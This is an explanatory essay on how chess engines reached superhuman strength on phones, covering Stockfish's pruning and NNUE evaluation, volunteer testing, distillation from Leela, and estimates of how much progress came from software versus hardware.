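A 10,000-fold difference in speed is a little over 13 doublings. At the 70 points per doubling that the Swedish association measured in 1995, slowing a program down that much would lower its rating by more than 900 points. Yet the phone's likely strength falls within Regan's estimate for Deep Blue, 2850 ± 190. Better search and evaluation must have made up for most of the missing speed. The estimates are too imprecise to determine which of the two machines was stronger.

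### Phones today

No match establishes when phones passed the best humans, but a rough estimate can start from HIARCS's figure of 2800 for the 2009 phone. By 2013 the Nexus 7 tablet had four 1.3 GHz cores of a type that phones also used. At 70 points per doubling, the faster clock alone would add about 90 points, for a total of 2890, slightly above Carlsen's record of 2882. The extra cores and four years of better software would have added more. If HIARCS's figure was 150 points too high, these gains might still have closed most of the gap, so the early 2010s are a reasonable guess.

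*Android Chess Engines Tournaments* lists results from that tablet. The main events allowed five seconds per move, and the two best engines, Critter and Stockfish, finished with estimated ratings of 2891 and 2854. As on other engine-only lists, these ratings can't be compared directly with human ratings.

Phone users now get new engines almost as soon as PC users do. Stockfish 18 came out on 31 January 2026 and gained up to 46 points over version 17, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026). In April, ChessMonitor (2026) released an app that runs it directly on iPhones and Android phones. The current release, Stockfish 19, is available from the project for both systems. The developers now also supply program files that detect the processor's features and choose the fastest code for it, so users no longer have to pick the right version.

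Stockfish has had a built-in speed test since version 17.1, but reliable published results for recent phones are hard to find, so a rough figure has to come from general benchmarks. On Geekbench 6, a test of everyday computing tasks, a single core of Apple's A19 Pro scores 3,914 and one of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 scores 3,831, according to Gizmochina's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 Tops Apple A19 Pro and Dimensity 9500* (2025). Two of the fastest desktop chips score about 3,400 and 3,500, according to 3DTested's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 shows up in Geekbench*. A forum member in *SF18 finally coming* measured nearly 1.3 million positions per second with Stockfish 15.1 on an Intel i7-6700K, a 2015 chip that is much slower than those two desktop chips.

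One core of a new flagship phone should therefore search about a million positions per second. The real speed could be lower, because a phone slows down when it gets hot and Geekbench doesn't measure chess. One user complained in *Samsung's next-gen Exynos 2600*, a forum thread from November 2025, that Stockfish was still very slow on many ARM chips. A cautious estimate for a recent phone is a few hundred thousand to a few million positions per second, far below Deep Blue's 200 million.

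A phone's exact search speed has a limited effect on its playing strength. In Kominek's experiment, the ratings of newer Stockfish versions levelled off near 3600, on the engines' own scale, above about 262,000 positions per move. Even a phone at the low end of the range searches that many in about a second.

In 2006 Rybka passed Kasparov's peak rating on the Swedish list using a 1.2 GHz Athlon. A current phone has a much faster processor and a far stronger program, so it should be well above the best humans even if the Swedish list overstated Rybka's rating by a hundred points or more. The chess columnist Rubery (2024), in *Mark Rubery Chess*, wrote that Stockfish or Komodo on a smartphone would also "handily defeat" Deep Blue. No one has played that match, but the comparison with Rybka supports the prediction.

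## How do modern chess engines play better on the same hardware?

A phone searches far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue did, so its strength has to come from better software. Modern engines skip most of the moves that Deep Blue would have searched, and they use a small neural network to score the positions they reach. Stockfish's developers keep improving the search and the network through small changes, which they test in games on volunteers' computers.

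### Searching fewer moves

Besides the safe cutoffs of alpha-beta search, modern engines skip moves that probably won't affect the result, or search them less deeply. At each position in the tree, an engine such as Stockfish goes through roughly these steps:

```
1. Look the position up in a table of earlier results.
     Deep enough result found?           → use it and stop
2. No depth left?                        → play out captures, score, stop
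3. Position looks too good to be true?
     Let the side to move pass.
     Still too good?                     → stop (null-move pruning)
4. Sort the moves, most promising first.
5. For each move:
     Too far behind for it to help?      → skip it (futility pruning)
     Late in the list?                   → search less deeply

(late-move reduction)
     Good enough to rule out the line?   → stop (alpha-beta cutoff)
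6. Save the result in the table.
```

The engine repeats this whole process at increasing depths, searching one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. Regan notes that nearly all chess programs use this method, called iterative deepening. The repetition adds relatively little time. If each round takes six times as long as the one before, all the earlier rounds together take only a fifth as long as the last. The engine also uses the results of each round to decide which moves to try first in the next.

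The table in steps 1 and 6 is a transposition table. Different move orders often lead to the same position, and the table saves the engine from searching it twice. To find positions quickly, the engine assigns a random 64-bit number to every combination of piece and square. Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares need 768 numbers, and 13 more cover whose turn it is, castling rights and en passant captures. The engine combines the numbers that apply to a position into one key with XOR, which cancels out a number used twice. When a knight moves, the engine updates the key with three numbers: those for the old square, the new square and the change of turn. The key determines where in the table to look. Each entry holds a score, the depth of the search that produced it and the best move. Even if that search was too shallow to reuse, its best move is a good one to try first.

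Engines typically try the move stored in the table first, then promising captures, then "killer moves", which are quiet moves that have just caused a cutoff in a neighbouring position. Even with perfect ordering, alpha-beta search grows about sixfold with each half-move (the square root of 35 legal moves), so engines can only reduce the search further by taking some risk.

Null-move pruning tests whether a position is so good for one side that the opponent would never allow it. Suppose Black could have limited White to +1 by playing differently earlier, and the engine reaches a position where White seems to be at +5. The engine lets White pass and searches Black's replies to a reduced depth. If White still has at least +1 after giving Black a free move, a real move should do at least as well. Black would therefore choose the earlier alternative, so the engine drops the line. This reasoning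 fails in zugzwang, where every move worsens a player's position and passing would be better. Zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, and engines can usually recognise the danger in advance.

Late-move reductions save even more work. If the ordering is good, the best move is probably near the top of the list, so the engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest to a lower depth. If one of the later moves turns out better than expected, the engine searches it again at full depth. Suppose it searches 4 moves to depth 12 and the other 31 only to depth 8. At a growth factor of 6, each shorter search takes 1/6⁴ = 1/1,296 as much work as a full one, so all 31 together take about 2% as much work as one full search.

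Engines use futility pruning near the end of a line. Suppose one half-move remains, and White needs to gain five pawns' worth of advantage for the line to matter. A quiet move rarely changes the evaluation by more than a pawn or two, so the engine skips the quiet moves.

These shortcuts can hide good moves. Regan points out that if late moves get only half the normal depth, the engine may not see a subtle checkmate until it has searched twice as deep as the mate. Engines use some of the time they save to search forcing lines more deeply. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which an engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times faster. The newer engine also had a better evaluation function, but its riskier search clearly didn't cancel out the gain.

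### What a lower branching factor is worth

The effective branching factor, b, is the number of times larger the search becomes with each extra half-move. Searching to depth d takes about b^d positions, so with N positions an engine reaches

d = log(N) / log(b)

Regan gives an effective branching factor (b) of about 6 with alpha-beta cutoffs alone and under 2 once late-move reductions are added. The table compares b = 6 with b = 2 for the same number of positions searched.

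| Positions searched | Depth at b = 6 | Depth at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (about a second on a recent phone) | 7.7 | 19.9 |
| 100 million | 10.3 | 26.6 |
| 36 billion (three minutes on Deep Blue) | 13.6 | 35.1 |

Reducing the effective branching factor b from 6 to 2 lets an engine search about 2.6 times as deep on any hardware. Searching 20 half-moves deep takes about a million positions at b = 2, compared with 3.7 quadrillion at b = 6. The formula used here, positions = b^depth, also fits Deep Blue fairly well, since its basic search reached about 12 half-moves.

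An engine with b = 2 examines most moves only briefly, so the depths in its column represent less thorough searches, and each extra half-move adds less playing strength. In Belle's tests, an extra half-move added about 200 rating points and took six times the work. At b = 2, an extra half-move requires only a doubling of speed, which added about 45 points in Kominek's test of Stockfish 11. Part of the difference between these gains comes from diminishing returns at high speeds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

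### A neural network for an ordinary processor

Stockfish's neural evaluation function originated in shogi, or Japanese chess. *高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数* (Nasu, 2018), written for that year's World Computer Shogi Championship, named the method NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed. At the time, the strongest shogi programs gave a weight to each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights. This was fast, but a simple sum couldn't express that an arrangement was valuable in one situation and useless in another. Neural networks could, but the ones shogi programmers had tried were so slow that most needed a graphics card.

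NNUE is fast because a single move changes very little of its input. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), a post on a mathematics blog, describes the first chess version. The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on e1 and my pawn is on e2". There are 64 squares for the king and 640 combinations of another piece and its square, plus one unused slot left over from shogi. This gives 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs from White's point of view and the same number from Black's.

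| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, White's view | 41,024 | 256 |
| First layer, Black's view | 41,024 | 256 |
| Second layer | 512 | 32 |
| Third layer | 32 | 32 |
| Output (the score) | 32 | 1 |

Each fact has a column of 256 weights in the first layer. The layer's result is the sum of the columns for the true facts, plus a fixed starting value. At most 30 facts are true in each view, one for each piece except the kings, so the program can ignore the other 41,000 or so columns.

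It can also avoid adding up those 30 columns again after each move. When White's pawn goes from e2 to e4, the new result for White's view is

```
  256 numbers from the previous position
− column for (my king on e1, my pawn on e2)
+ column for (my king on e1, my pawn on e4)
= 256 numbers for the new position
```

Black's view needs the same kind of update. A capture removes one more column from each view. If a king moves, every fact in that side's view changes, so the program has to add up that view's columns again.

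For an ordinary move without a capture, the two updates take 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions. The remaining layers take 17,440 multiplications in all. Calculating every layer in full would take about 21 million multiplications, over a thousand times as much work.

The network also uses small whole numbers, 16 bits long in the first layer and mostly 8 bits in the others. Modern processors can handle many of these in one instruction. Nasu's program used Intel's AVX2 instructions, which add 16 16-bit numbers at once, so updating one column takes 16 instructions. Phone processors have similar instructions. Adding and subtracting whole numbers also causes no rounding errors, so repeated updates stay exact.

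A graphics card would help little with such a small network, because alpha-beta search can't send it positions in large batches. The search often needs the score of one position to determine whether to search the next. NNUE evaluates positions one at a time with almost no delay. Nasu chose the size of the shogi network so that the program would search about as many positions per second as with the old method.

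Stockfish adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new version gained 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points over 60,000 games on one processor thread, and 89.5 ± 2.0 points over 40,000 games with eight threads and twice as much time. The neural version examined only about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. If halving the speed lowers the rating by 45 to 70 points, the better evaluation was worth roughly 140 to 160 points at an equal number of positions. The gain also varies with the processor, because some chips run the network's instructions faster than others.

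Later that August, the developers began using the old evaluation function in positions where one side was far ahead and the network everywhere else. The wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* puts the gain from this change at about 20 points. Stockfish 12, released in September, was 130 points stronger than version 11, according to *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers, 2020). The developers removed the old evaluation function in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 points weaker than the neural one.

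Stockfish's networks have grown since. In a later version of the source file *nnue architecture*, the first layer produces 3,072 numbers per view instead of 256. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The team also trained version 19's network with quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding to small whole numbers so that the network loses less accuracy when it runs.

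### How volunteers test each change

Stockfish's developers need a very large number of games to tell whether a change improves play. A gain of two Elo points means scoring 50.3% instead of 50%, and even the 60,000-game test of NNUE left an uncertainty of about two points. They get these games from a public system called Fishtest. It started in early 2013 and had 2,226 testers and 363 developers by July 2024, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

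When a developer submits a change to Stockfish, a server adds it to a queue. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains that each volunteer's computer downloads the current version, the changed version and a set of openings. It compiles both versions, plays them against each other and uploads the results. Most changes have to pass a test with short games and then another with longer ones. A short game takes about half a minute and a long one about three minutes, going by the running times in Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ*.

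The server doesn't set the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses: that the change makes no difference, and that it adds a chosen number of rating points. For each new result, the server works out how likely that result is under each hypothesis and updates a running total:

new total = old total + log(probability if stronger / probability if equal)

Good results raise the total and bad ones lower it. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the change passes when the total reaches log(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and fails when it reaches −2.94. Tests of clearly good or bad changes finish quickly, leaving more computing time for close cases.

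A useless change could still pass by luck if it were tried repeatedly. If each try had a 5% chance of passing, five tries would give a 23% chance of at least one pass. The FAQ therefore limits each idea to four or five tries, and the second test catches many of the changes that passed the first by luck. Changes that pass still tend to look better than they are, because luck helped some of them. Adding up their estimated gains would overstate progress, so the project also plays each new development version against a fixed older release.

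Developers also use the volunteers' games to tune settings such as pruning margins. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a method called SPSA, which shifts many settings at once in random directions and then moves them towards the values that score better.

Chess engines have improved through small gains that added up over successive releases. Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016, a gain the Stockfish team put at about 80 points per year. The table shows the gains the team reported for later releases. "Up to" means the best result among several test conditions.

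| Release | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | Up to 50 points | Version 15 |
| Stockfish 17 | Up to 46 points | Version 16 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | Up to 46 points | Version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 (2026, the latest) | Up to 44 points | Version 18 |

The developers estimate that people who analyse their games could get roughly the same quality of analysis at least six times faster on the same computer by upgrading from version 14 to version 17.

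### Learning from a larger network

A small network needs good training examples. For Stockfish's first networks, these came from the older version of Stockfish, which searched millions of positions to a moderate depth and scored them. The networks learned to predict those scores without searching. Each evaluation therefore included some of what a search would have found, and the engine could then use its own search to look further ahead.

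Leela Chess Zero, the volunteer project with much larger networks, provided a better source of training data. By cp4space's figures, Leela examined about 40,000 positions per second while Stockfish with NNUE examined 50 million. Leela's network was far too slow for Stockfish's kind of search, but it evaluated positions more accurately. Leela's volunteers had released their data under an open licence, and in June 2021 Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish was using a network trained on it.

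The method is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger or slower one:

```
Leela's large network scores billions of positions   (done once)
                       ↓
Stockfish's small network learns to match the scores (done once)
                       ↓
A phone runs the small network                       (every move)
```

Stockfish 14's training data combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Stockfish 18's training used more than 100 billion positions from Leela. A single machine evaluating 40,000 positions per second would take about a month to evaluate that many once, and Leela used more computation wherever it searched ahead before giving a score. Stockfish's small network can't reproduce everything in Leela's large one, but it doesn't have to, because Stockfish's search corrects many of the small network's mistakes.

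### Grandmaster play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind took distillation much further and removed the search altogether. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, producing about 15 billion examples. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict these scores. The largest model estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without considering any replies.

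This model, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. That is grandmaster level, but Lichess ratings are on a different scale from FIDE's, and computers have an advantage in fast games. Its rating against other programs there was only about 2300.

The result shows how much of a search's benefit a network can store, but playing without the search still takes a lot of computation. Each evaluation uses all 270 million parameters at least once, so comparing 35 legal moves takes at least 9.5 billion multiplications. Stockfish's 2020 network could evaluate about 500,000 positions with the same number of operations. The real gap is much larger, because a transformer repeats most of its calculations for every symbol in its description of the board. A small network combined with a search makes far better use of a phone's limited computing power.

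### Chess in 5 megabytes

In November 2024, FIDE and Google launched a contest for chess programs that need very little memory or computing power. It offered $50,000 in prizes, and entries closed on 11 February 2025. Pope (2024), in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, started a forum thread about it, where engine programmers summarised the limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Program size | 64 kilobytes, which one programmer took to mean compressed source code |
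| Memory | 5 megabytes, not counting Python and the contest's own software |
| Processor | One core |
| Time | 10 seconds, plus a delay of 0.1 seconds per move |

Stockfish's 2020 network would not have fitted, because its first layer alone has 10.5 million two-byte weights. That is about 21 megabytes, four times the memory limit and over 300 times the size limit. H. G. Muller, an engine programmer, predicted in the thread that only conventional alpha-beta engines with handwritten evaluation functions would have a chance of winning. He added that 5 megabytes should be enough for a transposition table. Another member thought that Stockfish's old handwritten version could fit if someone compressed its source code.

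Muller was probably right about alpha-beta search but too pessimistic about neural networks. A much smaller NNUE could leave out the king's position and use only the 768 combinations of piece and square as inputs. With 32 outputs and one byte per weight, its first layer would take about 25 kilobytes, leaving more than half of the allowance for the search. The contest attracted many entrants, and the standings in CLIST's *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2025) go down to at least rank 985. Its limits were also generous compared with early chess computers, many of which had only one kilobyte of memory, as one of the thread's members pointed out.

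## How much of the gain in chess came from algorithms and how much from hardware?

Better search and small neural networks strengthened chess engines while processors were getting faster. To separate the two effects, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) pitted a 2013 version of Stockfish against a 2021 version. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast in those years. By that measure, software contributed more than hardware. Other estimates of software's share range from 12% to over 80%, mostly because they measure different things.

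### Christiano's two matches

Hippke ran this test for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The aim was to learn how far progress could go if people put much more effort into software alone. Christiano proposed taking two leading engines from very different years and playing two matches:

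One way to separate the gain from algorithms from the gain from hardware is to slow down a new chess engine. The old engine runs on its original hardware and is compared with the new engine running on less and less computation, to find how little the new engine needs to play equally well. If it needs less computation than the old engine used, the saving comes from better algorithms.

Speed up the old engine
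  New engine on new hardware  v  old engine on more and more
  → How much computation does the old engine need?
```

In Christiano's example, the new engine beats the old one with 1% of the old hardware, so algorithms have cut the computing power needed for chess at that level by a factor of 100. But the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. The gain from algorithms is therefore 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second.

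The answers can differ this much because programmers tune engines for the hardware of their day. A programmer in 1995 couldn't test how a pruning rule behaves 25 half-moves deep, so an engine from that year may waste much of a modern PC's speed. Speeding up the old engine for the comparison counts this waste as algorithmic progress. Slowing down the new engine avoids this error, but few people still tune engines for slow machines, so the new engine probably plays worse at that speed than it would if programmers tuned it for them.

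Christiano also wanted the slowed engine to have no more memory than the old machine. He wanted it to run without opening books and endgame tables if producing them took more computation than the old engine's developers could have obtained. Otherwise the test would count knowledge that came from large computers as the work of programmers.

### Kasparov's level on an old PC

Hippke (2020) had already done much of the work for the slowed-down match in *Measuring hardware overhang*. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines without a neural network, could search. The slowed copies played 10,000 simulated matches against other copies and older engines. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert search speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and MIPS into the year when PCs reached that speed.

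Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware, at roughly 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, the level Hippke set for Kasparov. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if a program as good as Stockfish 8 had existed.

This is a hardware overhang, in which the hardware for a capability exists before the algorithms do. Hippke estimated that the overhang in chess was at most slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. Engines with large neural networks would have benefited less from old hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s PC, and some networks may not run on such machines at all.

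In 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment with a more transparent method. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, started from an independent rating list that gave Stockfish 8 a rating of 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That allows 22.5 seconds per move. At 777,000 positions per second, the engine searches about 17.5 million positions in that time. Hippke had it play a copy with half that budget, then had that copy play one with half as much again, and so on for 12 halvings. Subtracting each rating gap from the running total gave a rating for every budget. These are some of the results:

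| Positions per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's peak rating of 2851 falls between the third and fourth rows, at about 83,000 positions per move. This figure is approximate because the measurements are noisy. One halving lowered the rating by 108 points and the next by only 67. The starting rating also comes from an engine list. If that list is 100 points too high compared with human ratings, Stockfish 8 would need about 123,000 positions per move to match Kasparov's peak.

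Hippke concluded that PCs became fast enough for this in 1997, three years later than in the first estimate. PC engines of the day reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years. But the date depends heavily on how long the program may think. Hippke lists Stockfish 8's speed on several old processors, from which one can work out ratings for different thinking times:

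| Processor | Positions per second | Time for 83,000 positions | Rating at 22.5 seconds | Rating at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1,000 | 83 seconds | About 2550 | About 3000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6,200 | 13 seconds | About 2980 | About 3200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127,000 | 0.7 seconds | About 3250 | Over 3300 |

The 1997 date fits only if Stockfish has a few seconds per move. The 2006 date comes from the Swedish list, which uses tournament time limits, so three minutes per move is the fairer comparison. With three minutes, the 1995 Pentium searches 13 times as many positions as it needs. Hippke warns that speeds from before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, which might rule out the 386 but not the Pentium. The overhang was therefore probably at least 11 years, though limited memory on old PCs could have reduced it somewhat.

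In the forum thread *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, Hull asked whether a programmer from the future could have dominated chess on the small computers of the 1980s. Kai Laskos, a computer-chess hobbyist, answered that Stockfish 8 would have been at least as strong as Kasparov on the 14 MHz processor of a 1987 chess computer. He assumed a speed of 4,000 positions per second, based on his memory of a Stockfish version for an old Amiga computer, but he could no longer find that version. Hippke's 386 searched only about 30 positions per second for each megahertz. At that rate, the 1987 machine would search about 64,000 positions in Laskos's 150 seconds per move, for a rating near 2800, which is still close to Kasparov's level. Other members of the thread doubted that a modern engine would work well with so little memory.

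Deep Blue searched 36 billion positions in three minutes, about 430,000 times the 83,000 that Stockfish 8 needs to reach Kasparov's level. Comparing Stockfish 8 with PC programs of 1997 gives a much smaller reduction in computation. The 180 MHz Pentium Pro that Hsu used for comparison that year ran 32 billion clock cycles in three minutes. On Hippke's Pentium III, Stockfish 8 takes about 3,900 cycles per position, or 330 million for 83,000 positions, which is about a hundredth as many. Using the speed of the 75 MHz Pentium instead gives a reduction of about 32-fold. Both reductions are minimums, because PC programs of 1997 were still weaker than Kasparov at regulation speed.

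### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Speeding up an old engine was harder. Hippke and Christiano both favoured Fritz, a leading PC program of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 don't support the interface that modern testing software uses. Hippke instead ran Rebel 6.0, a top program of 1994, against a current Stockfish overnight on the same modern PC. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was very large. Hippke estimated that getting even ten draws would take 15 days of computing.

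Hippke therefore compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, and chose a good desktop processor from each year. The 2013 processor searched 10 million positions per second and the 2021 processor searched 78 million, about eight times as many. The two versions of Stockfish then played matches of at least 100 games in which Stockfish 3 had extra time. Stockfish 3 was level with Stockfish 13 when it had 32 times as much time (with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35).

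Counting in doublings makes the two contributions easy to compare:

| Source of progress | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 32 | 5 |
| Faster hardware | 8 | 3 |
| Both together | 256 | 8 |

Software accounts for five of the eight doublings, or 63%.

Hippke estimated from rating points that algorithms accounted for 50% to 70% of the gain. Eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each gap to get hardware's share of the gain, 50% or 30%, and credited algorithms with the rest.

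This calculation is flawed because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. The hardware gain has to be added to get the total. With the independent list, the total is 379 + 189 = 568 points, and software's share is 67%. With the Stockfish team's figure, it is 77%.

The lower figure, 379 points, is more credible than 631. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling, so the five doublings it needed should be worth about 315 points, which is fairly close to 379 but half of 631. The Stockfish team's matches between its own versions exaggerate progress compared with games against many different engines.

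All the games in Hippke's test lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold for longer games but did not check. With more thinking time, each doubling adds fewer points, so Stockfish 3 might need more than five doublings to close the same gap. But the gap would probably also shrink as draws became more common, so it is hard to say whether the number of doublings needed would rise or fall.

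Hippke's earlier comment under Christiano's question mistakenly reverses the split, crediting 70% of the gain to computing power and 30% to algorithms. The calculation compared 700 points from eight years of Stockfish development on constant hardware with 375 points from faster computers. Christiano asked whether the 70% should belong to algorithms, and Hippke agreed.

That calculation has a second error. Hippke assumed that computers had become 400 times as fast and that each doubling of speed added 70 points. A factor of 400 is 8.6 doublings, which would add about 605 points instead of the stated 375, which fits a factor of about 40. With 605 points from hardware, software's share would be 54% instead of 65%. With the eightfold increase that Hippke later measured, hardware would add only 210 points and software's share would be 77%. Another commenter pointed out that the 700 points for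 software and the 70 points per doubling were both probably too high.

### Comparisons over longer periods

The hobbyist Laskos also compared five top engines from 1987 to 2017, each on a typical processor of its time. He estimated how many points faster hardware had added in each interval, using a single core. These hardware gains appear to be on the scale of engine-against-engine games, where differences are larger than in games against people. Laskos multiplied engine differences by about 0.66 to convert them to the human scale. Applying the same conversion to the hardware gains gives this division:

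| Period | Total gain | From hardware | From software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 280 | 99 | 181 | 65% |
| 1994–2002 | 400 | 198 | 202 | 50% |
| 2002–2009 | 300 | 66 | 234 | 78% |
| 2009–2017 | 250 | 46 | 204 | 82% |
| Whole period | 1,230 | 409 | 821 | 67% |

Hardware mattered most in the 1990s, when the clock speed in Laskos's comparison rose from 66 to 1,500 MHz. Without the conversion, hardware would have accounted for half of the total. Counting only one core also understates hardware's contribution in the last two periods. A forum member in *The future of computer chess* remembered a study that credited 1,200 points to software and 600 to hardware over 30 years. The study was probably Laskos's comparison, since its totals before conversion were about 1,250 and 620.

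The 2014 phone match that Regan cites was an early attempt to speed up an old engine. Silver organised the match, described in *Komodo 8* (2014), after hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved only through faster computers. Komodo 8, running on a phone, won four games and drew two against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program running on a PC. If the result is reliable, eight years of software were worth more than the PC's 50-fold advantage in speed, compared with a factor of 32 in Hippke's test. But six games are very few, and Silver measured the speed difference with Komodo. Deep Shredder may have made poorer use of the PC's new processor.

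*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that top chess programs had gained around 50 rating points per year for four decades, and that the evidence was consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the gain. Grace calls the estimates very noisy. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association changed its test computer in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, but the new machine had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Using another rating list's figures for the effects of the cores and the operating system, Grace calculated that doubling the clock speed had added only 0 to 30 points. The usual rule of thumb on computer-chess forums was 60 points per doubling. Using a different figure for each doubling can halve or double hardware's estimated share of the gain.

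Across all six domains, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Individual cases varied much more. For one type of linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, software brought a 3,300-fold speedup and hardware a 1,600-fold one. Grace cautions that people often report such cases because progress in them was fast.

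At the other extreme, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings among chess programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, a program that searched ten times as many positions per second was rated 242 points higher, or 73 points per doubling. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with almost the same gain, 246 points, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

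The 88% isn't hardware's share of the progress, because computers and programs improved together and an analysis that includes only speed attributes gains from better software to speed. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use that power. They argue that the effect of speed is real because engineers have shown in experiments that more computation improves performance. Those experiments support a large effect, but they can't establish how much of the historical gain came from speed alone.

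The 2009 phone illustrates the problem. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to their data is

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

At the phone's 20,000 positions per second, this gives a rating of about 2120, at least 500 points below the phone's probable strength. For Deep Blue, it gives about 3090, well above Regan's estimate.

### Why there is no single percentage

Hardware's share of the gain can't be given as a single percentage, because faster hardware doesn't add the same number of rating points to every program. In Hippke's test of Stockfish 8, three doublings from 4,300 positions per move added 813 points, while three doublings from 2.2 million added only 62. The same eightfold improvement in hardware can therefore look like most of the progress or very little of it, depending on the starting point.

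The order in which one counts the improvements matters too. Suppose that Stockfish 13 gains only 62 points from eight times as much computation, as Stockfish 8 did at high speed, and that its 379-point lead over Stockfish 3 holds on 2013 hardware. Setting Stockfish 3 on the old hardware to zero gives these ratings:

| | 2013 hardware | 2021 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 441 |

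If Stockfish 3 moves to the new hardware first, it gains 189 points, and the new software then adds 252, or 57% of the total. If the software changes first, it adds 379 points, or 86%, and the new hardware adds only 62. Both calculations are correct, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either order. In these figures, the old engine gains more from the new hardware than the new engine does. Poor adaptation would have the opposite effect, because an old engine that can't use a fast machine properly gains less from it.

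Engine programmers disputed the same question in 2008. Some argued that most of the gain came from hardware, because methods such as late-move reductions need deep searches to show their full benefit. One of them doubted that a programmer sent back in time could write a significantly better engine for the old machines. Others thought the new methods would work at any speed. Michiguel, in *Hardware vs Software*, answered that the gain could not be credited to hardware or software alone, because the effect was "synergistic". Hippke's later results suggest that the sceptics underestimated what modern software could do on a slow PC, but the point about synergy still holds.

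The answer also depends on the level of play. Stockfish 8 needed at least 30 to 100 times less computation than the programs of 1997 to reach Kasparov's level on a PC. The PC processors in Hippke's list became about 560 times as fast between 1999 and 2021, so hardware may have contributed at least as much as software at that level. To reach the level of a modern engine, a program from the 1990s might need more computation than anyone could provide, in which case nearly all of the gain at that level would come from software.

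Some of the software gains in these tests also depended on better hardware. Training Stockfish 13's neural network and running the volunteers' test games, for example, would have been impractical on 1990s computers. Christiano wanted to leave such contributions out, but Hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13 includes them. An owner deciding whether to buy a new phone or update the engine can count them as software, but someone asking what programmers could have achieved without better computers would credit hardware with at least part of them.

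## How did superhuman Go get from a data centre to one graphics card?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It ran on 48 TPUs spread over many machines. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on one machine with four TPUs and beat that version in 100 games out of 100. Free programs now play above the level of the best professionals on a single graphics card. Most of the reduction in hardware came from better neural networks, which let the programs find good moves with much less search. But these programs have a weakness that people can learn to exploit, and no defence has fully removed it.

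### Why chess methods failed in Go

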